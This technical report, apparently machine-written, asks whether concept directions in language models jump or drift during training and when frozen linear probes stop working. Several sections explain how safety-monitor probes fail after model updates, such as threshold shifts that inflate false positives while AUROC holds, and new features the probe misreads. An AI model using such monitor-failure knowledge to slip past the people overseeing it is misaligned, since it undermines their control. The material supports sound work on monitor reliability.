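# Do concept directions jump or drift at training phase transitions, and when do old probes stop working?

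## Concept directions, probes and what would count as a jump

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Many concepts, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses such a direction to detect the concept. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, describes monitors built from these probes as an increasingly common part of the safety systems around deployed models.

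A probe is fitted to one version of a model, but training keeps changing the model. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so a researcher can fit a probe at one checkpoint and test it on another. A phase transition is a change that is fast compared with the training before and after it. In grokking, for example, a small network's accuracy on unseen problems rises sharply long after the network has memorised its training set. Induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier, also form within a short part of a training run.

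It is an open question how concept directions change at a phase transition. If they rotate sharply at transitions and stay fixed otherwise, whoever maintains a probe knows when to replace it. If they drift throughout training, a transition is no particular warning that the probe will stop working, and the probe needs checking on some other schedule.

### Activations, directions and probes

A transformer keeps a vector of d numbers for each token position. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The dimension d is often 768 in models with around a hundred million parameters and 4,096 in many models with seven or eight billion.

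A concept direction is a vector in this space along which the model represents a concept. The cheapest way to estimate one is to collect examples of both classes, average the activations of each, and subtract:

v = (mean activation of the positive class) − (mean activation of the negative class)

This is the difference-of-means direction. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) uses it to represent whether code is correct, and scores a new input by projecting the input's activation onto v. A larger projection means the input shows the concept more strongly.

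A linear probe computes a score w·x + b from an activation x and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. Probes are usually trained with logistic regression, which chooses w and b to make the training labels as likely as possible. This makes w a second estimate of the concept direction, alongside the difference of means. The two can differ because logistic regression can tilt w away from an irrelevant direction along which activations vary a lot, while the difference of means ignores spread. A comparison between checkpoints therefore has to use the same method and prompts throughout, or the concept direction can appear to turn only because the method or prompts changed.

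A concept may also have more than one direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one ordinary kind of truth worked on the others, but performed close to chance on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. A model's "truth direction" therefore refers to whichever mixture of directions the probe learned from its training examples.

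This report uses two metrics for probes, accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, and it depends on the threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. *proxymate* (2026) proves in two lines that any strictly increasing change to the scores, such as adding a constant to all of them, leaves AUROC unchanged because it preserves every pairwise order.

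Directions can also come without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. It turns each activation x into a long list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

A sparse autoencoder's training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once. Each vector fᵢ is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many more features than dimensions. Researchers work out what a feature stands for afterwards, from the texts that activate it. Two sparse autoencoders trained on two checkpoints may find different features, or the same ones in a different order, so it is hard to follow one feature through training. A crosscoder avoids this problem by training on several checkpoints together. It uses a single list of feature activations z for all of them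 but gives each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint.

### Comparing directions at two checkpoints

The basic measure of a turn is the cosine between the concept direction at one checkpoint and at the next, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In high-dimensional space, even a low cosine can reflect a real relation, because two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, their cosine scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.036 at d = 768 and 0.016 at d = 4,096. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, drew 10,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions for each of their probes and found an average absolute cosine of 0.0124, against 0.0125 in theory. At that size, even a cosine as low as 0.2 between two checkpoints is more than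 twelve standard deviations from chance.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes for whether a model takes a prompt to be a test, at several stages in the training of the openly released Olmo models. The probe directions from the stages after pretraining had cosines of 0.998 or more with one another. The base model's direction had a cosine with these of 0.72 (44 degrees) in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (34 degrees) in the 32-billion-parameter model.

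The upper end of the scale also needs a reference point, because two probes fitted at the same checkpoint on different examples will not give the same vector. Suppose the activations in each class have variance 1 in every direction, the class centres lie 4 apart, and the difference of means uses n examples per class. Two independent estimates then have a cosine of roughly 16/(16 + 2d/n), where d is the number of activation dimensions. With d = 4,096, this is 0.49 for 500 examples per class and 0.91 for 5,000. The true cosine is usually higher, because real activations concentrate their variance in far fewer than d directions and reusing the same prompts across checkpoints makes the errors partly cancel. Even so, a cosine of 0.8 between checkpoints is hard to interpret without the cosine between probes fitted to two halves of the data at one checkpoint.

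Even a real fall in the cosine could mean either that the concept direction turned relative to everything else in the model or that all activations turned together. For example, in two dimensions, if truth lies along (1, 0) and harm along (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between them is 0.6. Rotating the whole plane by 90 degrees moves truth to (0, 1) and harm to (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between the two concepts is still 0.6, but each now has a cosine of 0 with its old direction. An old truth probe still reads along (1, 0), so it no longer detects truth and instead responds strongly to harm, with the sign reversed.

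Apart from details of normalisation, rotating the whole space in this way leaves the model's outputs unchanged if the weights that read and write the activations are rotated to match. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a similar rotation across the layers of a single model. Most directions had an absolute cosine of about 0.5 with their own version two layers away and close to the random level eight layers away. Pairs of directions rotated together, so comparing them within one layer removed the effect of the rotation.

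Procrustes alignment does the same job between checkpoints. Run the same n prompts through both, subtract the average activation from each set, and stack the results as the rows of two n × d matrices, X for the old checkpoint and Y for the new. Then look for the orthogonal matrix R, a rotation that may include a reflection, that brings the old activations as close as possible to the new:

minimise ‖XR − Y‖² subject to RᵀR = I

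Here ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries. Expanding it gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·tr(RᵀXᵀY), so only the last term depends on R, and the task is to make that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UDVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and D diagonal with no negative entries. The trace becomes tr(D·VᵀRᵀU), a sum in which each entry of D is multiplied by a diagonal entry of an orthogonal matrix. No such entry exceeds 1. The sum is largest when that matrix is the identity, and this gives the solution

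R = UVᵀ

Mapping the old direction v₁ into the new space gives Rᵀv₁. If v₁ has a low cosine with the new direction v₂ but Rᵀv₁ has a high one, the concept rotated with the rest of the space. If both cosines are low, the concept moved relative to the rest of the space, or the two checkpoints differ by something a rotation cannot express, such as a stretch.

The method needs a lot of data because a rotation at d = 4,096 has about 8.4 million free parameters. With fewer prompts than dimensions, the fit leaves R undetermined in every direction the prompts do not cover. The alignment should be tested on prompts that were not used to fit it.

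### What a turn costs, and what a shift costs

How far can a direction turn before an old probe on it stops working? A simple model gives an exact answer. Let the two classes be Gaussian clouds with variance 1 in every direction and centres δ apart, and let the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, make an angle θ with the line between the centres. The probe looks at one number per example, the projection onto its own direction. Along that direction the centres are only δ·cosθ apart, while each cloud keeps its spread of 1. Put the threshold halfway. An example then lands on the wrong side only if it strays more than δ·cosθ/2 from its own centre towards the other, so

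accuracy = Φ(δ·cosθ/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same reasoning gives an AUROC of Φ(δ·cosθ/√2).

| Cosine | Angle | Accuracy, δ = 2 | Accuracy, δ = 4 | Accuracy, δ = 8 | AUROC, δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

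If the classes are widely separated, an old probe can stay accurate after the concept direction has turned a long way. At δ = 8, a probe that is 60 degrees off can still classify 98% of examples correctly. Steady accuracy from an old probe is therefore weak evidence that the concept direction has not changed.

The formula also implies that a probe can work for a long time and then collapse even if the direction turns at a constant rate. With δ = 8 again, accuracy drops only two points over the first 60 degrees of rotation, then falls to 0.85 at 75 degrees and to chance at 90. A plot of accuracy alone is therefore easy to misread as evidence that the direction changed suddenly.

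The plain cosine can mislead badly when activations vary more in some directions than in others, as real activations do. Ying and colleagues found pairs of truth probes with a plain cosine near zero where one probe scored an AUROC of 0.99 on the other's data. Their activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably in fewer than 200. A probe's weights along the other dimensions are mostly noise, which dominates the cosine but barely affects the scores. Suppose two probes share a weight of 1 on the one direction that matters, and each also has noise weights of total length 10, orthogonal to the other's, on directions where the activations don't vary. The probes make identical decisions, but their cosine is 1/101, which is below the chance level for 4,096 dimensions.

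The remedy is to weight the cosine by C, the covariance matrix of the activations:

weighted cosine of a and b = aᵀCb / √(aᵀCa · bᵀCb)

Ying and colleagues found that, across pairs of datasets within one model, this quantity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the plain cosine. They did not compare checkpoints. The result is roughly what one would expect, because if both classes share a covariance C, the accuracy formula above still holds exactly when cosθ is replaced by the weighted cosine between the probe and the best possible probe, and δ by the distance between the centres in units of the spread. The weighted cosine therefore bears on whether an old probe still works, while the plain cosine, which many papers report alone, describes only the geometry.

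A probe can also fail without any turn. Go back to δ = 4, leave the probe pointing exactly the right way, and add one fixed vector to every activation, as happens when training moves the average activation. Let m be the part of that vector that lies along the probe's direction. Both classes slide by m past a threshold that stays put, and accuracy becomes

½[Φ(δ/2 + m) + Φ(δ/2 − m)]

At m = 1, accuracy is 0.92, the same as for a turn of 46 degrees, and the false-positive rate has risen from 2.3% to 16%. At m = 2, accuracy is 0.75 and the probe flags half of all negative examples. AUROC stays at 0.998 throughout because both classes shift by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of examples unchanged.

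Shire and Kim set a harmfulness probe on the base version of Mistral 7B to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then ran the same probe on the instruction-tuned version. False positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

The size of a shift matters much less than its angle to the probe's direction. In the same study, 25 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions moved the average harmless activation by about 29 standard deviations, added up over all coordinates. That shift was almost exactly at right angles to the probe's direction, so the activation moved only about 0.04 standard deviations along it. The same number of steps on safety data moved the activation by 51 standard deviations, at a cosine of 0.04 to the probe's direction, which is about 2 standard deviations along it. At the layer in question, the probe then flagged 27 percentage points more of the harmful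 prompts than before.

Scaling the activations has a similar effect whenever the threshold is not at zero. If the class centres are at 8 and 12 along the probe's direction and the threshold is at 10, increasing every activation by a fifth raises the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 37%, again with no change in AUROC. Shire and Kim used only the mean and spread of the scores on harmless prompts to account for most of the changes they saw. Their estimates were within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations of model update and layer, compared with 73% when they used only the mean.

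### Why an old probe fails

The standard experiment compares a frozen probe with a refitted one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) defines a frozen probe as one fitted once and applied unchanged to other checkpoints, and a refitted probe as one trained afresh at each checkpoint. The refitted probe measures decodability, which is how well a linear classifier can recover the concept at that checkpoint. If the frozen probe fails while the refitted one does well, the concept is still present, but in a form the old probe cannot use.

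There are at least six ways for a probe to go wrong, and they leave different traces.

| Cause | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept direction turned | AUROC falls | stays good | the old direction misses the new one even after Procrustes alignment |
| The whole space rotated | AUROC falls | stays good | alignment restores the match |
| The mean or the overall scale moved | AUROC holds, the threshold fails | stays good | a new threshold is enough |
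| The model did not yet represent the concept | near guessing from the start | poor at the early checkpoint, good later | no stable early direction to compare with |
| The probe learned a surface cue | good on familiar prompts, poor on others | the same, if it trains on the same prompts | a classifier that only counts words does nearly as well |
| The information was lost | AUROC falls | falls too | a more flexible probe fails as well |

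These causes mix in practice. Duan found that retraining probes on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that stale probes had lost, which suggests that little information was lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on code and found that the refitted probe also got worse, by about half as much as the frozen one. They chose not to divide the loss into rotation and missing information. That caution seems right, because a refitted probe can also get worse when it has too few examples or when the information has moved into a form that no linear probe can read.

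The fourth row causes the most confusion in studies of early training. Fitting a probe always returns a vector, even when the activations contain nothing about the concept. Before the model represents truth, the fitted "truth direction" is noise or some accidental correlate, so its cosine with the direction fitted afterward is close to zero. A plot of cosines then appears to show a sharp rotation, even though there was no earlier truth direction to rotate. Only the refitted probe's score can reveal this error, and it has to be clearly above chance at both checkpoints before the change can be called a rotation.

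Probes can also mislead by relying on surface cues. This fault comes from the probe's training examples, so comparing checkpoints will not reveal it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed for moral meaning with pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", which differ by one word. A classifier that sees only which words occur, without using a language model, scores 0.86 on that dataset. A probe with a high score there may therefore be detecting individual words rather than moral meaning. If so, it will fail at every checkpoint on sentences whose moral meaning depends on how ordinary words combine.

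Behaviour can change without any change in the representation. In a small example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, the hidden state holds a yes-or-no label Z, equal to 0 or 1, and the model's scores for its two answers are 0 and Z − 2. The first score is always higher, so the model always gives the first answer and is right half the time, although a probe on the hidden state is right every time.

Suppose we replace the 2 with a number b, and training lowers b smoothly from 2 to 0.5. Accuracy stays at 50% until b falls below 1. The second answer then wins whenever Z = 1, and accuracy jumps to 100%. The hidden state stays the same throughout, so a jump in test accuracy alone is not evidence that any concept direction jumped.

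### What counts as a jump

A jump, in what follows, is a rotation per training step far above the rate on both sides. For two neighbouring checkpoints at steps t₁ and t₂, with concept directions v₁ and v₂,

rate = arccos(cosine of v₁ and v₂) / (t₂ − t₁)

Dividing by the number of steps matters because many training runs save checkpoints at uneven intervals. Suppose a direction turns by 0.05 degrees at every step, in a run with checkpoints every 100 steps and one long gap. Without the division, this steady turn could look like a jump across the gap.

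| Interval | Steps | Cosine between its ends | Turn | Turn per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 600 | 100 | 0.996 | 5° | 0.05° |
| 600 to 700 | 100 | 0.996 | 5° | 0.05° |
| 700 to 1,700 | 1,000 | 0.643 | 50° | 0.05° |
| 1,700 to 1,800 | 100 | 0.996 | 5° | 0.05° |

The last column shows that the direction turns at a constant rate, but in a plot of the cosines from one checkpoint to the next it appears to stay still, jump once and stay still again. It is easy to mistake steady turning for a jump in the Pythia models, because their checkpoints double in spacing up to step 512 and then come every 1,000 steps. A logarithmic time axis makes the problem worse. It gives steps 10 to 100 the same width as steps 100 to 1,000, although at the same constant rate the direction turns 4.5 degrees in the first interval and 45 degrees in the second.

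Dividing the turn by the number of steps creates another artefact, which works in the opposite direction. Suppose two fits at the same checkpoint typically have a cosine of 0.9 because of sampling noise, which is an apparent turn of 26 degrees. That is 0.026 degrees per step over 1,000 steps, but 0.26 over 100. A direction that never moved would therefore seem to turn ten times faster where checkpoints are 100 steps apart than where they are 1,000 apart. Random drift has a similar but smaller effect. The turn grows with the square root of the time, so the rate measured over 100 steps is about three times the rate measured over 1,000. The safest way to compare rates is to leave out some of the dense checkpoints so that all intervals are equally long, without subtracting anything by eye.

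A change in the learning rate can also look like a jump. The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights, so raising it makes everything in the model move faster, including concept directions. Most large runs raise it from near zero to a peak during warm-up, then lower it towards zero during cooldown at the end. In a linear warm-up over 1,000 steps, the learning rates of the last 100 steps add up to 19 times those of the first 100. If rotation were proportional to the learning rate, directions would turn 19 times as far in those last 100 steps as in the first 100, without any phase transition. When a suspected jump falls in warm-up or near a change of schedule, it helps to divide the rotation by the summed learning rate as well as by the number of steps, and to check whether unrelated directions sped up at the same time.

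No calculation can recover what happened between two neighbouring checkpoints. In the table above, the direction could have turned the 50 degrees between steps 700 and 1,700 at an even rate, or at 5 degrees per step over just ten steps, and the saved checkpoints would be identical. Reblitz-Richardson, working with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, calls the fastest changes "step-like at this resolution" and does not claim they are discontinuous. An even rate across a long gap does not rule out a jump inside it, and a high rate over a single interval gives only a lower limit on how abrupt the change was.

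## Toy models of superposition: feature directions that rearrange in steps

Nobody knows the true direction of a concept in a language model, so any measured change in its direction depends partly on the probe. Toy models avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the input features and can read each feature's direction from a column of a weight matrix at any training step, without fitting a probe.

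### How to fit five features into two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the standard network of this kind. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h of m numbers and then rebuilds the input from h:

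h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. When only feature i is active, h points along Wᵢ, column i of W, so Wᵢ is the feature's direction. If Wᵢ has length zero, the network does not represent the feature.

Without the ReLU, the network performs best when it represents only the m most important features, in directions at right angles to each other. With the ReLU and sparse features, it can represent more than m features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. When directions overlap, one active feature also changes the readings for its neighbours. But sparse features are rarely active together, and the ReLU removes negative readings. Two features in opposite directions can therefore share one dimension without error,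 as long as only one is active. A negative bias also removes small positive readings.

When all features are equally important and equally sparse, their directions settle into regular figures. Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms (cubes with one face twisted). Most of their networks had too many dimensions to draw, so they identified the figures by a number for each feature, its dimensionality:

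Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, the squared cosines between one direction and all five add up to 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

### Jumps in dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues tracked each feature's dimensionality through training in a network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs. The dimensionality of some features jumped from one value to another, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. In another network, with six features in three dimensions, training went through distinct stages, each a simple geometric change. The first network led the researchers to suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger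 models are made up of many small jumps. The idea originated in this 2022 work and rested on a few striking runs that they did not study in detail.

A feature's dimensionality depends only on the lengths of the columns and the angles between them, so rotating the whole space cannot change it. Dimensionality can also jump when no established direction has turned. If a new feature grows from length zero exactly opposite an existing one, its dimensionality rises from 0 to 1/2 and the existing feature's falls from 1 to 1/2, although neither has turned. Conversely, if two opposite pairs exchange partners, two directions turn by 90 degrees, but every feature ends with the dimensionality it started with.

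The loss curve is just as ambiguous. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a simpler network that can be solved exactly: a product of matrices with no ReLU. If the starting weights line up with the main patterns linking inputs to outputs, the strength a of each pattern grows as

τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where s is its final strength and τ sets the time scale. Each strength stays near zero for a while and then rises along an S-shaped curve, the strongest pattern first. When these rises are well separated, the training loss falls like a staircase. The directions of the patterns never change, so steps in the loss are not enough to show that anything rotated.

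### Polygons in the plane

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied networks small enough to draw every feature direction. Their main network represents six features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active at a time. They proved that various regular polygon arrangements of these directions are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero and training can stall. In a standard polygon with k corners, k features point to the corners at equal angles and the others have length zero.

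They then trained the network from a slightly disturbed square, for 4,500 passes over 1,000 examples. The loss stayed on one plateau, then fell quickly to another, and each plateau matched one of the arrangements they had classified. The table lists the arrangements along one route, followed by the hexagon. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is higher when the loss landscape around the current weights is less degenerate, meaning there is less freedom to change the weights without changing the loss.

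| Arrangement | Features represented | Loss | LLC, estimated | LLC, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one corner's output stuck at zero | 3 | 0.153 | 4.1 | – |
| Square | 4 | 0.104 | 5.8 | – |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 | 7.7 | 7 |
| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 5 | 0.062 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 | 9.0 | 8.5 |

The two squares in the table also use constant guesses for unrepresented features. The network can set such a feature's bias to 1/12, the feature's average value, which lowers the loss a little. The loss fell and the estimated LLC rose at every move along the route. The LLC estimates are noisy, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for the square, but their order mostly agrees with the theory.

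Chen and colleagues list eight kinds of transition, and only the move from square to pentagon forces established directions to turn. Six of the other seven lead from one version of the square to another. These bring one more feature into use, and in the standard versions the features already represented can stay at right angles. The other one changes only the bias of the unrepresented feature in a pentagon. The move from square to pentagon appears in three of the seven further runs in their appendix, which are all the runs with a transition among 30 random seeds. So even in this tiny network, started at a point chosen to encourage transitions, most of the sudden drops in the loss do not involve such a rotation.

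No training run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has the lower loss. The shift does occur in the Bayesian analysis, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, given the data. As the number of examples grows, this probability can shift abruptly from one arrangement to another. The theory predicted the shift from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and in sampling it occurred between 600 and 700. Chen and colleagues conjecture that every sudden move in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but the hexagon result shows that some Bayesian shifts have no counterpart in training, or at least only a very rare one. According to *Math for AI safety*, whether the Bayesian theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is still a central open question.

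### From four directions to five

Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, form a square, with directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, while a fifth feature, E, has length zero. E then grows midway between D and A, and the five directions spread out into a pentagon, with neighboring directions 72° apart.

If A stays fixed, B turns by 18°, C by 36° and D by 54°. Part of this is a rotation of the whole figure, which Procrustes alignment removes. The remaining turns are 27° for A and D, the neighbours of E, and 9° for B and C. A and B turn one way and C and D the other, so no rotation can undo all four turns. Plain gradient descent should produce nearly the same 27° and 9° turns, because rotating the whole figure does not change the loss and so the gradient has no component in that direction.

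Suppose a probe for A was fitted at the square and points along 0°. In Chen and colleagues' exact solution, the columns also grow from length 1 to 1.17. The table shows the probe's output when each feature is active alone at full strength.

| Active feature | Direction before | Direction after | Old probe, before | Old probe, after | Refitted probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 27° | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
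| B | 90° | 99° | 0 | −0.18 | 0.36 |
| C | 180° | 171° | −1.00 | −1.16 | −0.95 |
| D | 270° | 243° | 0 | −0.53 | −0.95 |
| E | none | 315° | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The old probe's reading for A barely changes, because A's column has grown longer, which offsets its rotation. But E now lies 45° from the probe and gives almost as high a reading as A. Someone who tested the probe only on examples of A would miss this.

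With a threshold of 0.5 and feature strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the old probe for A gives no false alarms when the features form a square. When they form a pentagon, it gives false alarms on 40% of the inputs in which E is active. A probe refitted along A's new direction, with the same threshold, gives none on those inputs. The old probe for B is only 9° away from B's new direction and gives false alarms on 6% of the inputs in which A is active.

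The AUROC of A's old probe, however, falls from 1.00 at the square to 0.90 at the pentagon, and refitting raises it only to 0.92. Most of the fall comes from crowding, which refitting cannot fix. Five directions in a plane must overlap, so a strongly active neighbour can score higher on the probe than a weakly active A. The turn in A's direction accounts for only 0.02 of the fall. For B, the old and refitted probes have the same AUROC.

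The fifth feature, E, is a clear example of a direction appearing for the first time. In the square arrangement, any linear probe for E has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the other four features form opposite pairs whose readings cancel out.

A feature can still be present when a linear readout scores poorly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives an example with two on-off features stored in opposite directions along one dimension, each active with probability p. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, whatever the value of p. A readout with a ReLU explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or 99% at p = 0.01.

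### What changes in larger networks

The plane exaggerates how much room a new feature takes. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use a formula for the smallest possible average squared cosine between r directions in m dimensions:

(r − m) / (m(r − 1))

Adding a fifth direction to four in the plane raises the lowest possible average squared cosine between pairs of directions from 0.333 to 0.375, an increase of one eighth. Adding one direction to 10,000 in 768 dimensions raises it by less than one part in 100,000. At that size, a new feature would hardly need to disturb the others, so a visible rearrangement would require many features to enter at once, or some other cause.

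Guo and colleagues also found a phase transition in networks with 10,000 features, but it appeared across separately trained networks of different widths, not during training. Above a critical width, the networks represented every feature. Narrower ones represented some features and left the rest near length zero, even though all features were equally frequent. The phase diagrams in *Toy Models of Superposition* also compare finished networks, trained on data of different sparsity or importance. Neither result shows how fast a direction turns within a single run.

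Other recent work gives reasons both for and against expecting steps in larger networks. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) finds that gradient descent in the toy model has stable end points at tight frames, which are arrangements that cover their space evenly, as a regular polygon does. This helps explain why a network would stay in one arrangement. However, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) finds that a related toy network learns features one after another when there is no superposition, but learns all 1,024 in parallel when there is, which would blur the separate steps.

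The regular figures also depend on the features being independent. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly specific to their model, and they found that correlations distort it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that correlated features form circles and clusters instead. Features for the months, for example, are arranged by how often they are active together. Many concepts in language are correlated, so there is little reason to expect a language model to move from one regular polygon to the next.

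The toy network uses the same matrix W to write each feature into h and to read it out, so a feature's readout turns with its column, and nothing else in the network fixes its direction. In a transformer, many later layers read the residual stream through their own weights. If one feature turns relative to the others, those weights must change too, or the later layers will read the wrong mixture of features.

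## Grokking in modular arithmetic: what changes before and at the jump in test accuracy

In the toy models, the experimenter chose the features before training. A small transformer trained on modular addition is closer to a real language model, because it learns its own features and researchers have to work out what they are. Modular addition is also the best-understood example of grokking.

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 gives 37, because the count starts again after 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do these sums, using 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy, measured on the remaining pairs, stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs (passes over the training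 pairs), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

The delay depends on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. With less weight decay the network took much longer to generalise, and without any regularisation it never did.

### Adding numbers by turning a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in the trained network. It places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a clock with P hours and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/P. The network then takes three steps:

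1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). The score is highest when c is the correct sum.

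On a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 = 2. With k = 1, each hour is 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and a sine of 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is two hours. Step 3 then produces the first row of scores below. The second row repeats the calculation with k = 2.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
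|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score, k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency raises the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. On a clock with 113 hours, one frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer eight hours off scores 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores 1.4.

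The network reads these values from ten directions in its MLP activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each frequency. The predicted wave explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the projection onto each direction. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions, the loss halved. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. These ten directions are the network's concept directions, and a linear probe for the sign of cos(w(a+b)) at k = 14 would estimate one of them.

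### Three stages of training

Nanda and colleagues measured how much of the final algorithm was present earlier in training. Their restricted loss is computed from only the five final frequencies in the network's outputs, so it falls as the Fourier circuit starts to work. Their excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers. They used these measures to divide training into three stages.

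| Stage | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | falls suddenly |

The circuit forms gradually over thousands of epochs, while test performance barely changes. Performance then improves suddenly during cleanup, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup.

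In a simple model, test accuracy can jump without any change in the Fourier circuit's directions. Suppose the circuit scores the correct answer g higher than each of the other 112, and what remains of memorisation adds independent normal noise with standard deviation s to every answer's score on unseen pairs. Test accuracy then depends only on g/s. It is 8% when g/s is 1, 31% at 2, 66% at 3, 91% at 4 and 99% at 5. If g/s starts at 1 and weight decay cuts the noise to a fifth while leaving the circuit alone, accuracy rises from 8% to 99%.

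*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still presents this three-stage account as the standard one. It also describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that is more efficient under weight decay. They correctly predicted that a network can lose its ability to generalise, which they called ungrokking, when training continues on a dataset below a critical size.

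Researchers had to know the final frequencies before they could define restricted loss, so they could apply this progress measure to earlier checkpoints only in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

### What a probe from the memorising stage would read

Nanda and colleagues did not fit a probe before the jump and test it unchanged afterwards. Their account suggests that a probe for the sign of cos(w(a+b)) at k = 14, fitted to the 512 MLP activations at epoch 1,000, may score well on the training pairs, because the network has stored their answers. On unseen pairs it should score close to chance, since the network does not yet use that frequency.

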